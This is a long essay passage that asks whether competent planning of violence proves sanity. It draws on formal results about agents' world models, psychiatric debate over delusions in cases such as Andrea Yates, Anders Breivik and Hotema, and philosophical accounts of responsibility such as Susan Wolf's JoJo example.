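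Even where actions differ, an agent with an immediate goal only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. A man who grabs a bottle in a bar fight needs to know that it will do more damage than his fist. Someone who spends three weeks getting a weapon, finding out where the victim will be and arranging an escape has to get many steps right in order, and a mistake about one can ruin the rest. So the theorem gives some support to the idea that preparation is better evidence of a sound world model than violence alone.

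### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Real agents sometimes choose at random, and they rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

Randomising agents have to meet a stricter condition, with d below one half. An agent that decided every bet by tossing a coin would win half the time, and since the best possible chance is never more than 1, it would always do at least half as well as possible. Its choices would not depend on the probabilities. For agents that do better than this, the limit on the error is looser than for agents that do not randomise. With P at 0.5 and d at 0.1, Cifuentes's formula gives about 0.12 for 50 attempts, compared with 0.075 for an agent that does not randomise. For 5 attempts it gives 0.59, which rules nothing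 out, because with P at 0.5 any guess between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the truth.

Oddly, the result for partly hidden environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Once the agent has chosen its side of the bet, it can do as well as possible by wandering at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually come back to the right state. It only has to get the opening choice right, which requires knowing the odds. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

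He also notes that the goals concern the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without realising it. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know how the environment works. This distinction matters for people because they have to judge their success by what they see. A man who wants to stop seeing a certain van outside his house can succeed by moving to another street, even if he is wrong about who was in the van.

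### From many goals to one plot

The agents in these proofs are competent at many goals, so a plot that shows competence at one goal is much weaker evidence. Richens and colleagues note that their proof does not need every goal of depth n, since a small set of bets is enough for each transition. Cifuentes showed that simpler bets also work, such as a choice between three successes in a row and five failures in a row. But the 20-state environment in Richens and colleagues' paper has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts for each combination and a different bet for every value of k, the basic procedure could involve 100,000 goals.

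*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much information an optimal policy for a single goal contains about the environment. In bits, it is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. The environment has 100 state-action pairs, so 46 bits would not be enough to record one yes-or-no fact about each pair. A policy also covers every state the agent might be in, whereas the police see only what a plotter did in the situations that came up.

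A plotter's choices also reveal more about how he ranks his options than about the odds he gives them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes two partly hidden environments that have different probabilities, but where every simple yes-or-no bet has the same best choice in both. An observer could learn the probabilities only by offering the same bet at many different odds. Similarly, a killer who takes a rifle instead of a knife presumably thinks the rifle is more likely to work, but his choice does not show whether he puts its chance of success at 90 percent or 60 percent.

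A defender of premise 2 can reply that plotters also pursue ordinary goals. M'Naghten ran a successful business and attended anatomy lectures, and most killers can drive, shop and hold a conversation. Someone who regularly achieves thousands of such goals must be right about a great deal. Nayebi's results support this reply because they require only that the agent do well on average over a range of tests. But he also stresses that what an agent must know depends on its tasks, and that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. M'Naghten could buy timber, pay his rent and follow a lecture without ever testing his belief that the Tories were persecuting him.

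The theorem is hard to apply to a murder for two other reasons. The proof assumes that the agent can return to the same state and try again, which nobody can do after killing someone. It also assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, but the police change their methods when they learn of a new kind of attack. The proof therefore does not establish that a killer has a world model, though these differences don't show that he lacks one. The case for premise 2 has to rest partly on common sense.

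### What the transition table leaves out

Even a perfect transition table covers only part of what people mean by reality. It lists what would probably happen next after each action. It leaves out the past, except where the past affects what happens next. A man who wrongly believes that his neighbour poisoned his dog ten years ago can still have a perfect table of what the neighbour will do tomorrow. The table also doesn't list which acts are wrong or what God wants.

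An agent's world model may also leave out causes. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can achieve all its goals as well as possible without knowing which of two simultaneous features of its environment causes the other. Suppose a burglar knows that the porch light and the alarm always come on together. If he cannot affect one without the other, he does not need to know which one triggers the other. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that agents do need causal knowledge to keep performing well when the environment itself changes.

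Richens and colleagues proved that a policy contains the information in a world model, but they say they cannot make "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows. An agent may have the information without using it to plan, just as an experienced driver may brake at the right moment without being able to give the stopping distance. Several legal tests depend on what the defendant knew or appreciated, so the difference between acting on information and knowing it could decide a case.

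If an agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own world model, the procedure can recover that model from its bets but cannot show whether the model is true. A man who wrongly believed that the burglar's door opened nine times out of ten would change sides at 45 out of 50, and the observer would infer his false belief. Only actual success is evidence that the agent's beliefs match the facts, so any conclusion about their accuracy depends on what the agent has succeeded at.

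### The weaker premise

Premise 2 holds in the weaker form suggested by Shane James's trial, that competent planning shows an accurate model of what the plan depends on. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a formal counterpart, that an agent which performs well on a range of tasks requiring long plans has an accurate partial world model. That model is limited to the actions those tasks involve, so the result doesn't show whether the agent's other beliefs are accurate.

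Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, offer a way to identify those beliefs. They call two environments control-equivalent if the same actions are nearly the best ones in both, for every relevant goal and in every state. An agent that confuses two such environments performs no worse for it. Anna confuses a world where the transmitter is deadly with one where it is harmless. If the only relevant goal is to burn the building, the best actions are the same in both worlds, so the success of her plan is no evidence that she is right about the transmitter.

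Competent planning shows that an agent's beliefs about the steps are true or at least lead to the same choices as true ones would, so calling them "accurate" is slightly too strong. A man who leaves his phone at home because he thinks it reads his thoughts will avoid location tracking just as effectively as a man who understands how phones work, even though he is wrong about something his plan depends on.

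How much competent planning proves about an agent's world model depends on the plan. A plan that works once may have worked by luck. A simple plan depends on few facts, while one with alternatives for a locked gate, a late bus or an unexpected witness depends on many more. Yamin and colleagues also proved that if a state looks the same in two environments but calls for different actions, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in each must keep something in memory that distinguishes them. Suppose an arsonist goes straight through a side gate on Tuesdays but waits on Wednesdays, when the guard comes round later, and the gate looks the same on both evenings. If he gets this right week after week, he must have kept some information about the guard's rounds.

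Under the weaker premise, proof of a competent plan rules out the kind of insanity in which a person does not know where he is or what his weapon does, but it does not show whether he had a true reason for using the weapon.

An observer could learn more by measuring competence against the agent's final goal. Boris wanted the building gone, and he succeeded. Anna wanted to save a hundred people, but none were in danger, so her fire saved no one. By that standard she planned badly, and an observer who already knew her goal could infer from the pointless fire that she was wrong about the transmitter. Richens and colleagues work out the world model from a known goal, while the opposite method is to start with a known world model and infer the goal. The argument about insanity uses a single plot to establish that the plotter's world model is sound, then uses that conclusion to place the fault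 in his goals.

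## Delusions and extreme beliefs that leave planning intact

If competent planning shows only that someone is right about the things his plan depends on, he may still be badly wrong about why he should carry it out. Anna, who wants to burn down a harmless transmitter to save her neighbours, is invented, but psychiatrists and courts have met real cases. They often disagree about which false beliefs are symptoms of illness and which are merely extreme.

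### What a delusion is

Delusions are fixed beliefs that persist against strong evidence. Typical examples are the beliefs that spies are following one everywhere or that one has enormous secret influence. Oslo District Court's *The 22 July case* (2012), the judgment on the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, quotes two of the psychiatrists who examined him, who describe delusions as ideas that contradict what other people perceive as real. They call a delusion bizarre if it is physically impossible, such as the belief that outside forces control one's thoughts. They add that an examiner must allow for what people in the patient's culture or subculture generally believe.

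Every part of the definition of a delusion has problems. A jealous man may have no good reason to think his wife is unfaithful and still be right, so a delusion need not be false. Many healthy people hold political or religious beliefs despite strong evidence against them. At Breivik's trial, the psychiatry professor Ulrik Malt testified that "completely impossible", a phrase from the diagnostic manual, has no clear definition. Rahman, Resnick and Harry (2016), in *Anders Breivik*, concede that a delusion has no essential elements and call this a problem of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

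Delusions also differ in how many other symptoms accompany them. ICD-10, the World Health Organization manual that the Norwegian psychiatrists used, includes incoherent speech and apathy among the symptoms of schizophrenia. For paranoid psychosis, also known as delusional disorder, the main requirement is one delusion or a set of related ones. A man with this condition might be certain that his neighbours are poisoning him and still do his job, remember appointments and drive safely. Rahman (2018), in *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, puts the disorder's prevalence at 0.02 percent, compared with 1 percent for schizophrenia. He suggests that the simplest way to recognise a delusion is to look for other signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality). That method works worst for patients whose only symptom is the delusion, who are also the most likely to plan well.

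### How a false belief can survive good reasoning

A false belief can last for years in someone whose reasoning is otherwise sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows one way this can happen:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | belief is true) / P(evidence | belief is false)

Anna gave a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, to the belief that the transmitter was deadly. Suppose the engineer's readings are 1,900 times as likely to come from a harmless transmitter as from a deadly one. Her odds then fall to 1 to 100, a probability of about 0.01, and she gives up her plan to set the fire. But suppose she also believes that the owners pay the engineer to show people harmless readings whatever the transmitter does. The readings are then equally likely either way, so she stays at 0.95. Her arithmetic is correct both times, but in the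 second case her false belief about the engineer prevents the readings from correcting her false belief about the transmitter. Her beliefs about petrol and guards rest on other evidence, which the supposed conspiracy does not affect.

Not every delusion works like this, and psychologists have looked for a more general flaw in reasoning. In 1988 Huq, Garety and Hemsley tested people with delusions using two jars of beads, one with 85 beads of one colour and 15 of another, and the other with the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one jar, and the participant can see as many as she likes before saying which jar it is. People with delusions tend to decide sooner than other people, often after one or two beads, which psychologists call jumping to conclusions.

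When Dudley and colleagues pooled such experiments in 2016, people with psychosis asked for fewer beads than healthy people, by about half a standard deviation on average. If the scores follow a normal curve, a person with psychosis would ask for fewer beads than a healthy person in about 64 percent of random pairings, compared with 50 percent by chance. An early decision is not always a bad one. The first bead identifies the right jar with a probability of 0.85, and if the second is the same colour, the probability rises to 0.97. The tendency to decide early might help explain why someone accepts a strange idea on thin evidence, but it is much too slight to stop him from reading a timetable or keeping a secret.

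Some people with psychosis have difficulties beyond their delusions. Bortolotti, Broome and Mameli (2013), in *Delusions and Responsibility for Action*, note that people with schizophrenia, as a group, have cognitive impairments even in remission and on medication. They add that a group average does not show whether a particular person was impaired, or whether the impairment affected a particular decision. Some people with the diagnosis function well and can partly control their delusions.

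### Andrea Yates

On 20 June 2001, Andrea Yates drowned her five children, the youngest six months old, in the bathtub of their Houston home. She had attempted suicide twice in 1999 and had been hospitalized twice that spring. About two weeks before the killings, her psychiatrist had taken her off an antipsychotic drug.

Yates later told psychiatrists that she was a bad mother whose children were heading for hell but would go to heaven if they died young. She also believed that Satan was inside her and that the state would destroy him by executing her. She drowned the children in the hour or so between her husband's departure for work and his mother's arrival. In May she had filled the bathtub for no obvious reason, saying only that she might need it.

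At her first trial, in 2002, even the prosecution's psychiatrist, Park Dietz, accepted that she was seriously ill. But he argued that she knew she was doing wrong, partly because she had hidden her plan. He reasoned that she would have told someone if she had really believed she was saving the children. The jury convicted her, and she received a life sentence.

Dietz had also testified that the television series *Law & Order*, for which he was a consultant, had recently shown an episode about a woman who drowned her children in a bathtub and was acquitted as insane. The prosecution suggested that Yates had seen the episode as a way out. There was no such episode, and a Texas appeals court overturned the conviction in 2005. In 2006 a second jury found Yates not guilty by reason of insanity, and she went to a state hospital.

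The evidence of her preparations was the same at both trials. It showed that she knew her husband's working hours and expected him to stop her. But a mother who thinks that only death can save her children from hell has a strong reason to hide her plan from a husband who disagrees. Her hope of being executed depended on a true belief, that Texas executes people for murder. One weakness is that the evidence about her motives comes mainly from what she said after the killings, although her history of psychosis was already on record. If her account is accurate, she wanted to protect her children, as most mothers do, and because of a delusion she believed that this required killing them.

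### Breivik's attacks and the two psychiatric reports

Anders Breivik prepared his attacks in secret for years. In 2006 he moved back in with his mother and spent much of his time playing the online game World of Warcraft. According to the Oslo District Court, he later compiled a political tract of nearly 2,000 pages that included a terrorism manual, learned how to make bombs, acquired weapons and joined a pistol club. In May 2011 he moved to a rented farm, where he built a bomb of about 950 kilograms.

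On 22 July 2011, Breivik parked a van containing a bomb outside government offices in Oslo, lit a seven-minute fuse and walked to a getaway car. The explosion killed eight people. Dressed as a police officer, he then drove to the ferry and crossed to Utøya, an island where the Labour Party's youth wing was holding its summer camp. He shot people there for more than an hour and lured some of them out of hiding by saying that the police had arrived. He killed 69 people on the island, bringing the total to 77. Rahman mistakenly gives the total as 72.

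The court appointed the psychiatrists Torgeir Husby and Synne Sørheim to examine Anders Behring Breivik. In November 2011 they reported that he had paranoid schizophrenia and had been psychotic since 2006, which would have exempted him from punishment under the Norwegian rule in force at the time. After a public outcry, the court appointed a second pair, Agnar Aspaas and Terje Tørrissen. In April 2012 they reported that he had a narcissistic and dissocial personality disorder but was not psychotic.

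The two pairs largely agreed about what Breivik had said and done. They differed over what it meant:

| Evidence | Husby and Sørheim | Aspaas and Tørrissen |
|---|---|---|
| Leading role in the Knights Templar | Grandiose delusion | Fantasy that he knew was his own invention |
| Talk of civil war and a seizure of power | Delusion | Extreme politics common in his subculture |
| Terms such as "justiciar knight" | Invented words, a sign of disordered thought | Terms that other people also used |
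| Withdrawal from friends and work | Decline caused by illness | Time spent preparing the attacks |
| Lack of feeling for his victims | Symptom of schizophrenia | Personality trait |

### The Knights Templar

Breivik claimed that a new version of the Knights Templar, a medieval military order, had held its founding meeting in London in 2002 and had given him authority to execute traitors. The police found no evidence that the new order existed. Husby and Sørheim concluded that he sincerely believed he was called to decide who should live and die, and that this belief rested on the high rank he thought he held in an organisation that was not real.

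Aspaas and Tørrissen pointed out that militant movements sometimes develop their own ranks, uniforms and greetings. They thought Breivik had made up the order to suit his idea of the future and had known this all along. They compared him to people who tell grand stories about themselves and back down when someone confronts them with the facts. They wrote that psychotic patients' stories, by contrast, often become vaguer and less probable under pressure.

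In October 2011 Breivik retreated from his claims about the order, telling the police that he had given them a "glossy picture" of it and that it was still being set up. Norway's Board of Forensic Medicine, which reviews forensic psychiatric reports, raised the concern that he may have been adapting his answers because he wanted the court to find him sane. But he had already described himself to a prison psychiatrist as a "foot soldier" on 9 September, more than two months before the first psychiatric report came out. The Oslo District Court also noticed that he talked freely about almost everything except the order. It thought he might have insisted that the order existed because he wanted to frighten the public, attract recruits and make himself look important.

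Bortolotti and colleagues describe a third reading, which they attribute to the psychiatrist Ingrid Melle. On this view, Breivik had schizophrenia throughout, but his symptoms had become milder by the time the second pair met him. *Ryddighet transparens og fakta*, a 2012 article in a Norwegian psychology journal, treats an isolated paranoid psychosis as the main alternative.<br>

*Ryddighet transparens og fakta* (2012) also describes a rule, stricter than Norway's, that exempts psychotic offenders from punishment only if psychotic ideas motivated the act. Under that rule, a court would have to ask whether Breivik killed because of his imagined rank or because of political beliefs he would have held without it.

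### Why the court held Breivik responsible

In a reversal of the usual roles, the prosecutors at Breivik's trial asked the judges to send him to a psychiatric hospital, while his own lawyers argued that he was sane.

The Oslo District Court went through the ICD-10 criteria for schizophrenia. The most important was a lasting delusion that is culturally inappropriate and completely impossible. The judges reasoned that a calling to kill for a cause is at the core of political and religious terrorism, so it could hardly count as impossible in the manual's sense. The psychiatrists Husby and Sørheim had themselves noted that many people in Norway and the rest of Europe shared Breivik's conclusions, but they had left this out of their diagnosis. Sørheim also testified that Breivik's unusual terms counted as invented words because they belonged to his delusional world. The judges warned that this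 was close to circular reasoning, since the words were supposed to be evidence of the delusions.

The judges ruled out paranoid psychosis because Breivik could accept correction and because the other professionals who had seen him found no signs of psychosis. A team of 18 had observed him in prison for three weeks, and a psychiatrist and a psychologist had met him regularly.

The judges also treated Breivik's planning as evidence. They wrote that he had shown stamina, impulse control and good cognitive functions, and found this hard to reconcile with years of untreated and worsening schizophrenia. Husby and Sørheim answered that he belonged to the third of schizophrenic patients who keep most of their cognitive abilities. If that figure is right, the planning is weak evidence against schizophrenia. Even if everyone without schizophrenia could have carried out such a plan, and only a third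 of those with it, the plan would multiply the odds against schizophrenia by three. Someone who began at even odds would end up 75 percent sure that he did not have schizophrenia, which is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. The planning is even weaker evidence against paranoid psychosis, which can leave those abilities intact.

Aspaas and Tørrissen thought Breivik's secrecy fitted poorly with psychosis, because psychotic people usually feel an urge to proclaim the injustice they think they have suffered. M'Naghten, who complained widely about the Tories, fits that pattern, but Yates does not.

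Famous Trials' *Verdict and Sentence in the Anders Breivik Trial* reproduces the judges' conclusion of 24 August 2012. They unanimously found beyond reasonable doubt that Breivik was not psychotic. They also refused to treat the killings themselves as a sign of madness, because extreme violence is not among the diagnostic manual's criteria for psychosis. They sentenced him to 21 years of preventive detention, which courts can extend for as long as he remains dangerous.

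Husby and Sørheim wrote that much of Breivik's picture of Europe seemed to have no factual basis. Aspaas and Tørrissen accepted that there might be obvious reasons to speak of a "flawed perception of reality" in his politics, but they did not count this as psychosis, since a subculture shared it. The judges could therefore find him sane without deciding whether his beliefs about Muslims and the Labour Party were true.

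### Whether a delusion settles responsibility

Bortolotti and colleagues think both sides at Breivik's trial gave the word "delusion" too much importance. They separate his "mundane" beliefs, the racist and anti-Islamic ideas he shared with other extremists, from his "idiosyncratic" beliefs about his own role. Both kinds were poorly supported, resistant to contrary evidence and potentially harmful, and both help to explain the killings. They argue that calling one kind delusional does not change how it helps to explain them, unless delusions also indicate some defect in how a person makes decisions. They regard that link as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

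Bortolotti and colleagues' main example is Bill, a young man with schizophrenia who attacked his neighbour after hallucinating that the neighbour was making loud noises and insulting him. The hallucinations help to explain the attack, but even if the neighbour really had been noisy, Bill would have been wrong to assault him and should have complained or called the police. Breivik, too, could have believed everything he said about multiculturalism and joined a political campaign instead. They conclude that a delusion is neither necessary nor sufficient for criminal insanity.

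The argument resembles the test the English judges gave in 1843, which is whether the act would be justified if the deluded person's beliefs were true. The argument works well for Bill because noise is such a poor reason for violence. Yates is a harder case. If only death could really have saved her children from eternal torment, she would at least have faced a terrible dilemma. So the content of a delusion matters, even if its presence alone does not settle the question.

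Bortolotti and colleagues also say that some further belief must have moved Breivik from his opinions to murder, but a goal could equally have done so. Two people who are equally sure that immigration threatens their country may differ in how much they value the lives of teenagers at a summer camp. Along with his false beliefs, Breivik may have had an abnormal goal, or an ordinary one to which he gave unusual weight.

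The same paper describes David Copeland, who killed three people and injured 139 with homemade nail bombs in London in 1999. The experts at his trial disagreed about whether he had schizophrenia or a personality disorder, and the jury convicted him of murder. John Gunn, one of the psychiatrists, maintained that Copeland undoubtedly had severe schizophrenia, and that courts ignore medical opinion when the public regards a crime as inexcusable. If Gunn was right about the diagnosis, Copeland is another competent planner with a psychotic illness. The conviction does not prove Gunn wrong, because the jury had to decide whether Copeland was responsible as well as whether he was ill.

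### Extreme overvalued beliefs

Some psychiatrists want a separate category for people like Breivik. The German neuropsychiatrist Carl Wernicke introduced the "overvalued idea" around 1900, and the American psychiatrist Paul McHugh applied it to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Rahman and colleagues developed it into the "extreme overvalued belief", which is shared by others in the holder's cultural, religious or subcultural group. The holder relishes, elaborates and defends the belief. It comes to dominate his mind and grows more resistant to challenge, and he may commit violence in its service.

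An obsession also dominates the mind, but the person finds it unwelcome and resists it. Someone with obsessive thoughts of killing is usually horrified by them and rarely dangerous. Delusions are harder to tell apart from overvalued beliefs because people defend both. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the two mainly by whether other people share the belief and whether the person has other symptoms of severe mental illness. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues, 2025), a review of research since 2005, adds that delusions usually begin suddenly while overvalued beliefs grow gradually. People with overvalued beliefs also tend to care more about what others think of them.

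The terminology is inconsistent. DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, defines an overvalued idea as one that other members of the person's culture do not ordinarily accept, which is the opposite of what Rahman and colleagues require. It also says that the person can admit the idea may be untrue. ICD-11, the successor to the manual used in Breivik's case, is closer to the older European meaning. The review found that psychiatrists tend to write about overvalued and delusion-like beliefs, while social scientists write about extreme and radical ones, and that the meanings of these terms often overlap.

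Kristinsdottir and colleagues cite preliminary findings that forensic psychiatrists can distinguish delusions, obsessions and overvalued beliefs with substantial accuracy when they have definitions and guidelines. *Extreme overvalued belief and the legacy of Carl Wernicke* goes further and calls extreme overvalued belief a validated concept. But psychiatrists could sort beliefs correctly under a definition even if it didn't mark a real difference in how people think. Critics in the review object that the category is too broad and that psychiatrists mostly apply it after a crime, when they already know that the belief led to violence.

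A more basic objection is that a belief does not become better founded because other people hold it. Bortolotti and colleagues make this point about Breivik's racism, which was no better founded than his private fantasies. The internet makes the objection more pressing, since a man with a strange idea can now find a few hundred people who agree with him, and his belief may then no longer count as a delusion even though he has no better evidence for it.

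Whether others share a belief may still be a clue to where it came from. People learn most of what they know from others, and someone who grows up in a sect can acquire absurd beliefs the same way he learns geography, by trusting what he is told. Randi Rosenqvist, a psychiatrist who examined Breivik, similarly said that a sect's leader might be deluded without all its members being so. Rahman cites a study in which 343 religious psychiatric outpatients were asked whether demons had caused their illness. Fifty-six percent of those with schizophrenia believed this, as did 48 percent of those with anxiety disorders, so a doctor could not have told from the belief alone which patients were psychotic.

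The category also doesn't fit Breivik neatly. Other extremists shared his hatred of Muslims, but nobody is known to have shared his professed belief in his own rank in the Knights Templar, the belief the experts disagreed about most. The case for his sanity therefore depended heavily on the finding that he did not really believe it.

An extreme overvalued belief does not explain an attack by itself. Kristinsdottir, Ebner and Whitehouse (2025), in *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities*, stress that most people with such beliefs never become violent. They expect the danger to be greatest when a person feels at one with his group, thinks that outsiders threaten its existence, demonises them and approves of violence. The belief that outsiders pose a threat is about facts and may be false, while approval of violence and devotion to the group have more to do with the person's values.

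### Hotema and the witches

Hotema, a member of the Choctaw nation, concluded from reading the Bible that witches were real. He killed a woman he believed was a witch, thinking it was his sacred duty. His lawyer argued that this belief was an insane delusion. The trial judge told the jurors that if Hotema truly held this belief and knew that he would be punished, he had only reached an erroneous conclusion, which was no excuse. In *Hotema v. United States* (1902), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this instruction satisfied the M'Naghten rule.

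The case is hard to classify because Hotema believed both that witches exist and that a particular woman was one. Many people in many societies have shared the first belief, so it would not count as a delusion under a definition that exempts shared ideas. The second may have been his alone. Yet someone who believes in witches will sooner or later suspect a particular person, and people in societies that fear witches have often done so without being psychotic. The ICD-10 criterion in Breivik's case would not settle the matter either, because belief in witchcraft is not culturally inappropriate everywhere, even if witchcraft is completely impossible.

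The explanation of the killing is much the same whichever label is right. Hotema wanted to do his religious duty, a common enough goal, and he wrongly believed the woman was a witch. He needed no false beliefs about weapons or where to find her. If he had stopped believing in witches, he would have lost his stated reason for killing her, just as Anna loses hers.

The Yates and Hotema cases therefore count against different steps of the argument about insanity. Yates planned competently while a delusion gave her a reason to kill, so her planning does not show that she was sane. The courts did not accept that Hotema was insane, but that does not show that the fault lay in his goals. A false belief can explain a competent planner's actions whether or not a psychiatrist would call the belief a delusion.

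## Whether knowing right from wrong is part of understanding the world

Yates and Hotema held false beliefs about hell and witches, respectively. On the moral-ignorance explanation, a killer is right about all such facts and only fails to know that killing is wrong. If wrongness is part of reality, he also misunderstands reality, however well he plans.

### Socrates on wrongdoing

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates claims that nobody does wrong knowingly, a view that philosophers call Socratic intellectualism. The *Meno* contains a short argument for it. People who want bad things either think those things are good or know that they are bad. Those in the first group really want something good and have made a mistake. Nobody is in the second group, because bad things harm whoever gets them, harm makes people miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable.

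At most, this covers things that are bad for the person who wants them. A murder is bad for the victim but may be good for the murderer, so Socrates also needs to show that doing wrong harms the wrongdoer. In the *Gorgias*, a teacher of rhetoric named Polus offers King Archelaus of Macedon as a counterexample. According to Polus, Archelaus got his uncle and his cousin drunk and killed them. Then he threw his seven-year-old half-brother, the rightful heir, into a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Polus thinks most people would envy a man who got a throne this way. Socrates replies that Archelaus is wretched, because injustice damages the soul as disease damages the body. He argues that tyrants do what seems best to them but don't get what they want, which is to live well.

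If Socrates is right, everyone has the same final goal, and Archelaus is wrong about how to reach it. The abnormal-goal explanation would then be true of no one. But that conclusion depends on the claim that injustice always harms the wrongdoer more than it benefits him. Polus's story doesn't support that claim, since Archelaus planned well, got the throne and kept it for more than a decade.

Socrates also has to explain people who say they knew better but gave in to temptation. In the *Protagoras* he compares them to people who misjudge size at a distance, and says they miscalculate because a nearby pleasure looks larger than it is. Aristotle objected that this contradicts what people plainly observe. A man can light a cigarette while agreeing with every word of the health warning on the packet, and his mistake seems to lie in his planner rather than his beliefs.

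### The case of JoJo

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) also connects wrongdoing with a failure to understand, but she does not rely on the claim that wrongdoers are miserable. Her best-known example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, Jo the First. JoJo grows up at his father's side and comes to share his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a wholehearted yes.

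Wolf's question is what makes someone responsible for his actions. Her argument runs as follows.

1. Doing what one wants is not enough for responsibility. A kleptomaniac wants to steal but may hate having that desire.
2. Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and other philosophers therefore proposed that a person is responsible if his actions express his "deep self", meaning what he values or wants to want.
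3. JoJo meets this condition, because he fully approves of his own cruelty.
4. Even so, it is doubtful that he is responsible, since perhaps nobody with his childhood could have turned out differently.
5. One might conclude that responsible people must have created their own deep selves. But nobody can do that, so nobody would be responsible for anything.
6. Criminal law does not ask defendants to have created themselves. It asks whether they were sane, which is a question about the condition they were in and not about how they came to be in it.
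7. Under the M'Naghten rule, a sane person knows what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong. More generally, sanity is the ability to recognise the world for what it is, both in its facts and in its values.
8. JoJo lacks this ability where values are concerned. He is therefore not fully sane and not fully responsible.

On this account, a perfect planner can be insane. Suppose JoJo has a complete transition table for his country and always picks the action most likely to get him what he wants. He knows which officers are loyal, how long a prisoner can survive and which villages will revolt. Since such a table leaves out right and wrong, he could use it without error and still fail Wolf's test. Premise 1 would remain true, because JoJo's insanity would consist in a defective grasp of reality. His planning would not show that his grasp was sound.

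Wolf's sense of insanity differs from the medical and legal ones. JoJo has no disease of the mind, so an English jury that followed the M'Naghten rule would have to convict him. Wolf's test also applies to many more people than psychiatry or the law would call insane. She suggests that it explains why people hesitate to hold slaveholders of the 1850s or Nazis of the 1930s fully responsible, since their societies encouraged what they did. By her test, a whole society could be partly insane and still run efficiently.

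Wolf does not think all wrongdoers are like JoJo. In a later book she describes Rose, a professor who watches television when she should be grading papers. Rose can see what she should do, and nothing stops her from doing it, so she is to blame. If Socrates were right, nobody could be like Rose. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, doubts that the line between JoJo and Rose is as clear as Wolf needs it to be. Rose's failure, like JoJo's, may have causes she did not control, such as her upbringing or lack of sleep, and if such causes excuse JoJo, they might excuse everyone.

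Russell would blame both of them. Unlike a young child or an animal, JoJo understands moral norms and why people resent him for breaking them. No argument will change his values, but Russell regards this as JoJo's bad luck, not a reason to stop treating him as a moral agent. This reply separates knowing that other people condemn torture from knowing that torture is wrong. A competent dictator usually needs the first kind of knowledge, because he has to predict who will turn against him.

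### Wilson's objection

In 1996 the philosopher P. Eddy Wilson objected that nobody can apply Wolf's test without a theory of right and wrong. An examiner must decide what the moral truths are before finding that JoJo cannot recognise them. Examiners who disagree about abortion or eating meat could then disagree about who is sane, and a government could declare its opponents insane for holding values it considers wrong.

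Wilson wanted to judge sanity by practical rationality, using seven conditions taken from Edwards. By that standard, JoJo is sane and blameworthy. His standard is close to premise 1 as the rival view of atrocities uses it, since a person can reason well in practice and still have terrible goals.

Fields (1996), in *Commentary on "Sanity and Irresponsibility"*, argues that Wilson has not kept morality out of his own test. Wilson's seventh condition requires values that the agent holds, or would hold, when free from coercion, but Edwards's original wording also required enlightenment and impartiality. An impartial person does not count his own interests, or those of his tribe, for more than anyone else's, so the condition already excludes some moral views, such as the view that people should do whatever benefits themselves. It would probably exclude JoJo too, since he ranks his own whims above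 his subjects' lives.

Wilson also appealed to value pluralism, the view that several incompatible ways of life can each have their own virtues. Fields replies that pluralists accept only morally acceptable ways of life, and that they again need a standard of right and wrong to decide which ones are acceptable.

These replies show that Wilson's list needs changing, but they do not answer his objection to Wolf's test. An examiner could drop the seventh condition and ask only whether a person reasons well about means. JoJo would then be sane, and nobody would need a moral theory to reach that result. However, a finding of sanity would no longer indicate whether a person understands right and wrong, which is what most courts ask about.

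### What people think about JoJo

Wolf's fourth step relies on readers agreeing that JoJo is probably not responsible. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, found that their students agreed only after a good deal of coaching. The students could not believe that JoJo was unable to see that torture is wrong. They agreed only when their teachers exaggerated his isolation, and they changed their minds again when the example was Uday Hussein, the son of the Iraqi dictator Saddam Hussein.

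The two philosophers then ran an experiment at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, giving each of three versions of the story to 30 students. One version described a cruel dictator and did not mention his childhood. Another followed Wolf's story and added that the country was entirely cut off from the outside world. In the last version, JoJo also spent a year in a developed country at the age of 21 and learned that other leaders respect their subjects because they value their lives. The students rated the dictator's blameworthiness on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 4 ("somewhat") to 7 ("completely").

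The dictator without a childhood story scored 5.8 on average, and half the students gave him a 7. The isolated JoJo scored 4.77. If the childhood story had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 100 (p = 0.023). No student thought the isolated JoJo was entirely free of blame. The JoJo who had been abroad scored 4.93, not significantly different from the isolated JoJo's score.

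So people excuse JoJo a little, but much less than Wolf expected. The last result surprised the researchers, who had thought a year abroad would make him more blameworthy. A defender of Wolf could say that if learning about decent leaders makes no difference, JoJo must be unable to change, which is what she means by insanity. Faraci and Shoemaker reply that not knowing something is different from being unable to know it. People often ignore evidence against what they already believe, and someone with JoJo's upbringing might need far more than a year abroad. They suggest the students thought he should have known better but made some allowance for how hard that would be.

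The experiment cannot show which of these interpretations is right. None of the stories described JoJo as unable to learn that torture is wrong, and the students rated his blame, not his sanity. With 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest effect of the year abroad, as the researchers acknowledge. The students may have thought that the JoJo who had been abroad knew torture was wrong and did not care, in which case they were blaming him for his goals.

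### Moral facts and motives

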